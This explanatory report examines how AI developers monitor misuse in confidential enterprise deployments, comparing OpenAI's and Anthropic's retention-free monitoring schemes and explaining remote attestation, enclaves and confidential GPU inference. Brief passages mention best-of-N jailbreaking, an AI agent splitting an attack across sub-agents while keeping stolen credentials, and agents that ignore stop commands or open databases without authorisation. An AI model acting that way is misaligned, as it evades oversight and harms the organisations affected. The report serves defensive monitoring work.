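# Checking AI Safety Monitoring in Private Deployments through Hardware Attestation

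## Why do confidentiality and safety monitoring conflict?

Companies that make AI models usually scan the text that users send and the model returns for signs of fraud, hacking or work on weapons. This is difficult when the customer is a large bank. The bank may want one of the most capable models to read contracts, client files and its own code, but rules govern who may see privileged legal material or non-public financial information, and the people cleared to see it work for the bank, not the AI company.

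Anthropic worked on this problem with more than 100 customers and with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of these organisations found it hard to use a model whose maker keeps their data. Adding another firm that stores data obliges them to notify all their own customers and update contracts. If someone has to read a suspicious conversation, they want one of their own staff to do it. Technology companies have similar reservations. In June 2026 Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the new data retention terms.

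The law sometimes allows the developer to keep data. A US hospital can send patient records to Anthropic under a business associate agreement, the contract that health-privacy law requires for outside firms that handle such records. Under the rules in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic then protects the records with encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of deleting them immediately. A good part of the conflict therefore seems to come from contracts, internal rules and promises to clients, and only some of it from legal bans.

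### Who can see what

Here, a private deployment means any use of a model under terms or technology that keep the developer from seeing the customer's content. It involves up to three parties. The developer made the model and wants its safety checks applied. The customer is the organisation whose prompts and outputs are to stay confidential. The host runs the physical machines and may be a cloud company, the developer or the customer.

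Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the data centre and later on a disk, but a model ordinarily computes on readable text, so the host, meaning whoever controls the machine, could in principle copy that text while the model is working on it. In the simplest arrangement, which is not private, the model's developer is also the host. This is the default for a company that sends requests to OpenAI's models through its API (the interface that lets other firms' software use them). OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and generally keeps them for up to 30 days.

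The developer has reasons to monitor use even when it trusts the customer. Anthropic reports attempts at misuse that range from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some involving credentials stolen from enterprise customers. A criminal can therefore send traffic through a reputable bank's account, and the bank would presumably want to know. Both sides have an interest in detecting such misuse, but they disagree about who may inspect the traffic.

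### Kinds of private deployment

In the mildest kind of private deployment, the developer still hosts the model and changes only what it keeps. Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic does not store prompts or responses once it has returned the answer, and OpenAI offers eligible customers a similar arrangement. The developer's machines still handle the content in readable form and run automated checks on it. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that judge whether an input or output breaks the usage policy, and it may keep the text itself for up to two years if its systems flag a session. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company retains images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report, for manual review regardless of the contract. OpenAI also shifts some of the enforcement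 to customers with ZDR, who must make sure that their own users follow its policies.

When a cloud company serves the model, the developer often cannot see customers' prompts, but the cloud company may be able to. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS staff run, one account per developer in each region. The developers cannot enter those accounts, so they see neither the logs nor the customers' prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts with OpenAI when it serves OpenAI's models, though Microsoft employees may read samples that its abuse monitoring has flagged.

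Cloud providers differ in whether they share customer data with the model's developer, even for the same model. AWS stores retained Claude Fable 5 traffic itself and does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers who use that model through Google must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The company that bills the customer may also not be the one that handles the data. Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS, whereas Amazon handles it on Bedrock.

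A single-tenant service reserves machines for one customer inside a data centre that another company runs. The cloud company Cirrascale offers something close to this. Government bodies and businesses can run Google's Gemini models on their own infrastructure in Cirrascale's data centres, according to the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

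The most isolated kind of deployment runs the model on the customer's own premises. Google sells this as Google Distributed Cloud, and Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes two versions. In the connected version, Google manages the software on hardware that the customer owns. The air-gapped version runs on hardware from Google with no link to Google's cloud or the internet, and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* advertises it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". DataCentreNews UK reports that Google cannot shut it down remotely. However, under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the generative models are available only where Google operates the system, and only through an API, so the developer can still be involved in running the machines even when they are disconnected.

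### What safety monitoring needs to read

Monitoring consists of several activities, and they differ a good deal in how much of the customer's content they need.

The most basic form of monitoring is a classifier that runs on each request. An April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. The service can then block the answer or let it through. The classifier has to read the whole text, but only during the request, and nobody has to store anything, so real-time classifiers are largely compatible with ZDR. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, when the company temporarily offered ZDR on its most capable generally available models, it changed only the storage and review of data and kept the classifiers running on all traffic.

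Some misuse does not show up in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Attackers running espionage or extortion campaigns can also spread the steps over many sessions and accounts, so that each step looks like routine work. To find such patterns, an automated system has to compare requests made at different times, so somebody has to keep them for a while, which conflicts directly with ZDR. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the analysis is necessary but have differed over who should hold the text. Anthropic imposed 30-day retention on its most capable models, while OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find the patterns without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content.

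Human reviewers can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but to do so they need to read the actual words of a flagged exchange, often with some of the surrounding conversation. Microsoft restricts this access to authorised employees, who look up individual requests from secure workstations after a manager approves. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to have human review removed, and some have no right to permit it. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

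The reviewer does not have to work for the developer, as the banks argued. A bank's own security team is well placed to judge whether an employee has misbehaved or someone has stolen a password. It is a much weaker check when the bank itself is breaking the usage policy, because the team is then reviewing its own employer.

Enforcement needs the least content. A developer can ask a customer for an explanation, slow its traffic or suspend its account if it knows which account is involved, what kind of violation it is and how serious it is. A short report, called a safety signal, can provide this information without including any of the customer's text. The exceptions are appeals, in which a customer may have to show what it was really doing, and reports to the authorities. Such reports are not rare. For January to June 2026, Anthropic lists 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material that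 it found by matching files against known images, and another 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material.

A developer that hosts its own model under zero data retention (ZDR) can keep the per-request classifier and most enforcement, but it mainly loses the ability to detect patterns across requests over time. In a cloud company's data centre, classification, enforcement and longer-term analysis may all continue, but the host may perform them instead of the developer. On an air-gapped machine, the classifier may work well, but the developer would receive no signal from it.

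### Why neither side can check

A zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract binds the provider, and the customer could sue or leave if a breach came to light. But the contract doesn't give the customer a way to detect a breach. The customer receives the same answer whether the server discards the prompt or copies it first.

Microsoft customers can check whether the company has turned off data storage for abuse monitoring by looking on their account page for an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". This helps catch an account that was set up wrongly, but customers still have to trust Microsoft to report accurately on its own systems. The terms can also change. Anthropic may withdraw its temporary ZDR option, and OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, for instance where it needs to investigate severe risks.

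A developer can also lose sight of how its model is used once the model runs on someone else's machines. In an April 2026 court filing, Anthropic said that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's usage policies rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but by its own account it cannot see whether the Pentagon observes those limits.

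OpenAI took a different route with the same customer. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software itself, so that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines and can update its classifiers when needed. Staff with security clearance also stay involved. This addresses the developer's worry by keeping the developer involved in the deployment, but customers who want an air-gapped machine usually choose it to keep the developer out.

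Google's terms for its air-gapped product rely on the contract instead. They apply its policy on prohibited uses and make the customer solely responsible for the model's output if the customer disables or modifies the safety filters, where the service permits this. Google would still need another way to learn that a filter was off. A developer can miss a gap in its safeguards even on its own platforms. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. A developer would have far fewer chances to notice such a gap on a machine it cannot reach.

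The customer and the developer therefore both depend on statements about software that they cannot inspect. Two hardware features could help. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the host's own software cannot read. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what software was loaded, so that a distant party can check it. In principle, the customer could use these features to confirm that the host cannot read its prompts, and the developer could use them to confirm that its safeguards are present. The question is whether a developer can, in practice, confirm that its safety classifiers and usage policies are in force inside a customer's private deployment without reading the customer's data.

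## How do OpenAI and Anthropic monitor confidential customers today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer a form of zero data retention (ZDR) in which software still compares a customer's requests over time. Anthropic first insisted on holding the data itself. OpenAI then announced a way to leave the data with the customer, and within weeks Anthropic confirmed that it was building something similar.

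### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the backlash

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping every prompt and answer from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale with extra safeguards, particularly on hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners. Anthropic calls them Covered Models, meaning models so much more capable than earlier ones that misuse would carry elevated risk. It has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

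Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated ZDR, and it applied wherever they used the models, including through cloud companies. Anthropic enforces the rule in software. According to its API documentation, a request to Fable 5 from an organisation without retention returns an error. An organisation can turn retention on for a single workspace and keep ZDR in the others.

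By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If automated systems flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the text. These internal controls are fairly strict, but the approved reviewers are still outsiders to a bank that is not allowed to show its files to any.

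Some of the first objections came from users of Amazon's Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that some teams had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed there. To use the new models, they had to turn on an account setting called "provider_data_share". Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Teams that had changed the setting still had data sharing on for models they could no longer use, and InfoQ advised them to block the setting centrally.

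Security analysts at Securosis complained that Amazon had given customers' security teams no warning. Amazon served the models through a separate access point that the usual monitoring tools did not cover. Its documentation also didn't explain how customers would learn of a change to the retention policy for a model they already used.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the private questions.

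Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike its retention rule. Anthropic also warned of real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It kept the rule because it considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

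OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August, a week after that report, it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to find such attacks and still offer ZDR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Microsoft and the data company Databricks were among the early testers, and that the Wall Street Journal read the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

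Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule, and in September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The work had probably begun well before OpenAI's announcement, given how many customers Anthropic had consulted. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to soften the rule. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public.

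Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models under ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. For those customers, Anthropic went without the analysis it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have judged that a bank's internal tools pose less risk than models sold openly, but the concession suggests that customers' objections strongly influenced the decision. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta that month. Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule by default to customers outside the programme.

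### Why both companies want to compare requests

The two companies largely agree on the problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access and what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

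*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each part might look like just a small technical job to a classifier that checks one request at a time.

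Both companies also want to catch agents that misbehave when no criminal is directing them. OpenAI describes an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. Anthropic's system looks for agents that exploit software flaws to get into databases their users never meant them to open. The customer is the likely victim in these cases, so it has its own reason to want the monitoring.

These examples make a plausible case for longer-term analysis, but neither company's announcement reports how many attacks such analysis finds that per-request classifiers miss, or how often it raises a false alarm. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had disclosed exactly what counts as a "cyberattack" or as "unsafe".

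### How Private Safety Processing works

Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing (PSP), existing classifiers first judge each request individually, as they do under ordinary ZDR. PSP then needs stored prompts and answers to compare. These stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and the customer has to set up this storage before using the service.

In August OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which it stores the content encrypted on its own machines. The customer controls the keys, and OpenAI's staff have no copy. OpenAI's current API documentation describes what may be the same option under the name Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off". It says the logs are encrypted and OpenAI excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. That passage does not say who holds the keys, and refers readers to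 an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper for details.

OpenAI can also move a customer to this second option by using its right to withdraw ZDR for particular models. For at least one interface, the Decisions API, OpenAI may then keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.

In both arrangements, OpenAI's automated systems search the content for patterns across related requests. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal with the category and severity of the activity but none of the text. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. Staff cannot open the conversation even after the systems flag it.

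The customer receives the full alert and investigates it using its own records. It can choose to share relevant material with OpenAI to appeal a decision, explain that the activity was legitimate, or support an investigation into confirmed abuse. This protects confidentiality, but a customer that contests a suspension may have to reveal some of the text it wanted to keep confidential. OpenAI has to base its enforcement decisions on a label alone unless the customer shares more.

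### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system also stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, for example in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Anthropic calls this material Sealed Safety Data. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. When the beta opened, support for Microsoft's Foundry service was planned but not yet available.

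Accounts differ on how long the customer must keep the material. The Stack reported that customers could apply their own retention policies, whereas DeepLearning.AI expected the 30-day requirement to stay. This matters to Anthropic because the software has little to compare if a customer deletes its records after a day.

The customer can encrypt the data with its own keys, set the access rules and log who uses the data. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that turns on only one of them does not get all the protections. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data. Some functions also stop working. The interface for submitting large batches of requests rejects new jobs, and a customer-managed key turns off structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format)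 on the Covered Models.

Automated systems then scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Anthropic runs this detection on its own platform. Amazon runs it on Bedrock, and Google runs it on the Google-managed version of Claude. In both of those cases, the data never leaves the provider's environment.

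When Anthropic hosts the model, it runs the monitoring software itself, so it knows whether the software is running. On Bedrock, it relies on Amazon to run the software, and the public descriptions mention no technical way for Anthropic to confirm that Amazon does. After EFS-eligible customers' temporary zero data retention ends on 31 December 2026, AWS plans to retain all their Covered Model traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

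When the detection system finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The customer can collect the report from its own storage or through an API and feed it into the software its security team already uses for alerts. The report contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own records. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer also needs staff to work through the alerts.

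Anthropic's announcement describes these flags as going directly to the customer, and does not mention a copy for Anthropic or an appeals procedure. Anthropic can still act on other information, such as the per-request classifier results it keeps under ordinary ZDR. But if only the customer receives the cross-request findings, EFS mainly helps honest customers find intruders and misbehaving agents. OpenAI's design gives the developer somewhat more information, because it receives a category and severity even when the customer would prefer not to report anything.

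### When staff may still see content

OpenAI still manually reviews suspected child abuse images under PSP. A classifier scans images and files when a customer submits them, so a false alarm can lead an OpenAI employee to see an innocent customer's image, such as a hospital's medical photograph.

Anthropic has a wider exception that allows it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years. The documentation lists ZDR and the arrangement for health data under this rule, but does not specify whether the rule also applies to EFS. If it does, that is hard to reconcile with the report that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. A customer would want its contract to specify whether the rule applies.

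OpenAI has another exception, called Safety Retention. When it withdraws ZDR from a customer because of severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag as a likely violation and have people read it. OpenAI must first tell the customer in writing. This gives the customer a chance to stop using the model, but it also warns a customer under suspicion that OpenAI is investigating.

### What an outsider can check

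OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that their employees will not read the content. This is a weaker promise than saying their systems cannot read it. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, software that scans the data has to unlock it first, wherever it is stored, and the company wrote that software. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how this step works or published an independent audit of its design.

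A customer can still check some things itself. It can see what has arrived in its own storage. According to Anthropic's help page on customer-managed keys, the key stays in the customer's own key service, and the cloud provider's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with it. That page covers stored chats, projects and files, but the EFS announcement promises customer keys and audit logging for the monitoring data too. A customer could use such a log to notice if the software decrypts records at an unexpected time.

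The log cannot record what the software did with the text after decrypting it, or whether copies were made earlier, when the model needed the unencrypted prompt to answer. The customer has to take the company's word on both. Deletion also matters for legal reasons. When a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs for a copyright case, OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never held their data. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

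Enclaves and remote attestation are meant to reduce this kind of uncertainty, and OpenAI is interested in them. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads a team called Private Stack, gave a talk titled *Improving Safety with Privacy* at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. The abstract lists encryption, confidential computing (running software inside enclaves) and remote attestation among the technologies that "can provide strong technical guarantees about how data is accessed and processed". Tetali argues that they could support safety checks without routine human access to the data.

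The talk's abstract also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents, software updates and which components a customer has to trust. It calls the field "an open area of exploration" and does not mention PSP. OpenAI's August announcement and the description of PSP in its API documentation do not mention enclaves or attestation, and they give outsiders no procedure for confirming that OpenAI's staff cannot reach the content. The talk is therefore evidence that OpenAI was studying attestation for safety monitoring, but not that PSP uses it. Anthropic's announcement of EFS does not mention enclaves or attestation either.

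The table below compares the two systems. "Contract" covers signed terms and published policies, which a customer can enforce or complain about but cannot see being followed. "Technical check" means one of the parties can verify for itself whether the claim is true.

| Claim | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
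| Place of storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's own cloud account | Technical check for data in the customer's storage; contract for the absence of other copies |
| Control of keys | Customer, for content stored at OpenAI, according to the August announcement | Customer, if it chooses this option | OpenAI: contract. Anthropic: technical check, through the log of key use |
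| Monitoring set up before use | Customer must configure storage | API refuses Covered Model requests that do not meet the retention rule | OpenAI: contract. Anthropic: technical check by the developer, on its own API |
| Software that reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google | Contract |
| Signal to the developer | Category and severity, without content | None described for patterns across requests | Contract |
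| Information for the customer | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or responses | Technical check, since the customer receives it |
| No reading by the developer's staff | Promised, except for suspected child abuse images, legal duties and Safety Retention | Promised; unclear whether the two-year rule for flagged sessions applies | Contract |
| Appeals | Customer chooses what to share | No procedure in the announcement | Contract |
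| Proof of which software ran | No attestation in the announcement or API documentation | No attestation in the announcement | Neither |

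## How does remote attestation show what software is running?

Developers and customers need remote attestation as well as an enclave's isolation, because an isolated program could still be the wrong one. They need the isolation because even the right program gives little protection if the host can read its memory.

On an ordinary cloud server, software called a hypervisor divides the machine among several virtual machines and can read the memory of each one. A processor that supports enclaves prevents this with memory isolation, which blocks all software outside the enclave, including the hypervisor, from certain parts of memory, and memory encryption, which scrambles data on its way to the separate memory chips. The processor generates the encryption key itself and keeps it in registers that no software can read. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026)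 explains that the hypervisor still allocates memory and devices but sees only encrypted data. The hypervisor can also see when and where the enclave reads memory, which can leak some information.

The model can therefore compute on readable text that the host cannot copy. But isolation doesn't limit what the program inside does with the text. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an AI assistant in an AWS enclave and confirms that it is exactly the software they chose. AWS cannot read the assistant's prompts, but Anthropic can, because the assistant sends them to Claude through Anthropic's API.

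### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the processor loads the firmware, which loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), which finally runs an application such as a model server. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any part of the file gives a completely different one. The machine then combines the new hash with the value already in a protected register:

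$$M_i = H(M_{i-1} \,\|\, H(s_i))$$

Here $s_i$ is the software loaded at stage $i$, $H$ is the hash function, $M_i$ is the register's value after that stage, and the two bars join two values end to end. The final value is the measurement. A malicious bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel it loads, but the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's own hash.

Suppose a developer's model server contains the line `block_threshold = 0.80`, so it blocks any answer that the safety classifier scores above 0.80. Someone at the host changes the number to 0.99, and almost everything gets through. The table shows what happens to the register. The values are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64 or 96.

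| Stage | Hash of the original | Register afterwards | Hash of the altered version | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7c1e | a41f | 7c1e | a41f |
| Kernel | 03b9 | 5d20 | 03b9 | 5d20 |
| Model server | e6d2 | c87b | 91fa | 2e64 |

The developer expects c87b, receives 2e64 and refuses to trust the machine. The host cannot write c87b into the register, because the hardware only allows it to add further hashes. Finding extra software whose hash would bring the value back to c87b would take an impossible amount of computation.

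The mismatch shows that something changed, but not whether the change was malicious. A harmless bug fix would also cause a mismatch, so someone has to issue a new expected value with every release. The check covers only what the machine hashed. If the server read its threshold from a separate, unmeasured file, changing the threshold would not change the measurement.

Measured boot records the state of the machine at launch but doesn't stop any software from running. Secure Boot, a separate feature, blocks software without an approved signature from starting. Because measured boot only covers launch, an attacker who later takes over the kernel could alter programs without changing the launch measurement.

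### One attestation, step by step

The AI company Cohere sells a private deployment called Model Vault Encrypted, in which the customer runs a small program, the proxy, on its own computers. The proxy checks the enclave before it sends any prompt. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the procedure, which on AMD processors works roughly as follows:

1. The proxy sends the enclave a fresh random number, called a nonce. Without it, the host could save a good report, change the software and present the old report again.
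2. The processor produces a report that contains the measurement, the nonce, the version of its firmware and whether debugging is off. It signs the report with a key that belongs to that chip.
3. The proxy checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to AMD. Anyone can create a key and sign a hash with it, so the proxy needs AMD's certificate to know that the key belongs to a real AMD processor.
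4. The proxy compares the measurement and settings with a list of approved values.
5. The proxy takes an encryption key from the report and uses it to encrypt the customer's prompt.

The signed report must cover the enclave's public encryption key because the host controls the network. Otherwise, the host could pass on a genuine enclave's report but substitute its own key, and the customer would encrypt the prompt for the host. The enclave generates its pair of keys when it starts, and the private key never leaves its memory. The host can still carry the encrypted prompt to the enclave, but cannot read it.

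On Intel processors, the enclave in Cohere's service instead sends its evidence first to Intel Trust Authority, a checking service that Intel runs. If the evidence passes, Intel's service issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the customer's proxy checks the token. This is simpler for the customer, but it makes Intel responsible for the checking as well as the chip. Intel offers customers a way to confirm that the checking service runs unmodified code inside enclaves.

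Someone who doesn't own the data can also use this procedure. Gloria Z points out that an outside auditor could request a report from the same enclave and review its software without seeing any prompts. A developer could in principle check a customer's private deployment this way.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

A failed check is of little use to a developer if the customer already has a working copy of the model. Key release deals with this by keeping the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) encrypted until an enclave passes its check. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how this works. The enclave loads the encrypted weights and sends its signed report, with a temporary public key, to a key management service. The service checks the report and returns the decryption key,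 encrypted with the temporary public key so that only the enclave can read it.

The program inside the enclave is then just a loader with no secrets of its own, so the developer can let anyone inspect it. The same program can also serve many models.

The security of the weights depends heavily on who controls the key service. The easiest choice is the cloud company's service, in an account that belongs to the developer. However, an attacker who took over the administrator's login could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without any enclave. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer must build it securely and check the reports correctly. The key service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND's two highest security levels for model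 weights effectively require this, but it is difficult where enclaves have no permanent storage.

Key release gives the developer control over which software starts, but probably much less control afterwards, because the enclave already has the weights in memory. The developer could write the software to request a new key at intervals, but an air-gapped machine has no network connection for sending the request.

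### Source code, builds and public logs

A measurement such as c87b identifies a program but does not describe what the program does. If the developer supplies both the program and its expected measurement, a successful check shows the customer only that the developer's program is running, and that program might save every prompt.

The customer, or an auditor it trusts, therefore needs to read the source code and to know that the program in the enclave came from it. A compiler turns readable source code into a binary, the file that the machine runs, and whoever controls this step could add something that is not in the source.

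A reproducible build closes this gap. The developer uses a set version of every input, including the compiler and all outside code, so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. The customer can build its own copy, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the signed report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final enclave image. They recommend using as little outside code as possible, because a flaw in any of it could expose the prompts or the weights.

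Many projects don't achieve this. According to Gloria Z, a common substitute is to have an outside service such as GitHub Actions build the program and sign a statement of which source code it used. The customer then has to trust the service. Analysts can also use specialised tools to compare the binary with the source code, which is slower and presumably less conclusive than checking that two files are identical.

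Even when the code is readable, a developer could publish a clean version and give one customer a different version with its own valid measurement. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of releases that a company can add to but can't quietly delete from. If customers accept only measurements in the log, a special version for one customer has to be listed publicly too. Cohere publishes its approved measurements in signed releases. On AMD machines, the customer's proxy installs a release only after checking a signature tied to a public log called Rekor. The log doesn't show that a release is safe, so somebody still has to read the code.

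### What the main systems isolate

Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, had little memory and required developers to write special software. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so an ordinary model server can run inside with few changes. But the operating system is now inside the protected boundary too, so a flaw in it can expose the data.

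| System | What it isolates | Who vouches for the signed report |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine, with encrypted memory | AMD, through a key in the processor |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine, with encrypted memory | Intel, through a key in the processor |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a larger one, without storage or its own network connection | AWS, through its Nitro hardware |
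| NVIDIA confidential computing mode | The GPU and its memory, together with its encrypted links to the processor and to other GPUs | NVIDIA, through a key in the GPU |

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA vouch for reports from their hardware but usually don't host it. AWS does both, because it designs the Nitro hardware and runs the data centre. An AWS report can protect a customer against the developer and intruders, but it offers weaker protection against AWS itself. AWS promises in its service terms that its operators have no access, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has reviewed the design.

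All four systems require the user to trust a manufacturer. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could produce valid reports for software that never ran. Researchers have also attacked the chips themselves, as a later section describes.

### Bringing GPUs inside the boundary

Large models run mainly on GPUs, which have their own memory that the processor does not protect. A confidential virtual machine alone would leave the prompt exposed as soon as the software sent it to the GPU.

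NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can start in a confidential mode, which disables debugging and many performance counters because these could reveal what the GPU is computing. The GPU then produces its own signed report and sets up an encrypted connection with the processor. In Cohere's service on AMD machines, the customer's proxy uses an NVIDIA service to compare the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's published values. The customer accepts the deployment only if both the processor and the GPU pass.

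Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a way to use a GPU that lacks these features. The hardware or hypervisor gives the enclave sole access to the GPU, and the designer treats the GPU as an extension of the enclave. Data then travels unencrypted between the enclave and the GPU, so this approach is more vulnerable to some attacks.

When a model is too large for one GPU, every GPU that holds part of it has to be in confidential mode, and the links between them need encryption. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one server. The amount of traffic depends on how the developer divides the model. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer and have to combine their results at every layer. In expert parallelism, GPUs hold different specialised parts of the model and generally exchange less data.

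This choice had a large effect in tests by Asad and Grunseid (2026), reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. When GPUs shared the attention layers of a 229-billion-parameter model, the loss of speed grew from 9% to 14.5% as the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For a 397-billion-parameter model that avoided this kind of sharing, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as the input grew. Each test used a single server. Asad and Grunseid expect encrypted traffic between servers to be harder but did not measure it, so there is some doubt about how models that need several servers would perform.

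### How much slower is confidential inference?

Most recent measurements show a loss of about 1% to 20% of throughput, the number of tokens the machine produces per second. With badly configured software, the loss can reach nearly 40%.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google Cloud. They report speed gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are about 15% and 17%. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

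| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 7 billion parameters | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | About 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% |
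| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 2.8–3.6% |

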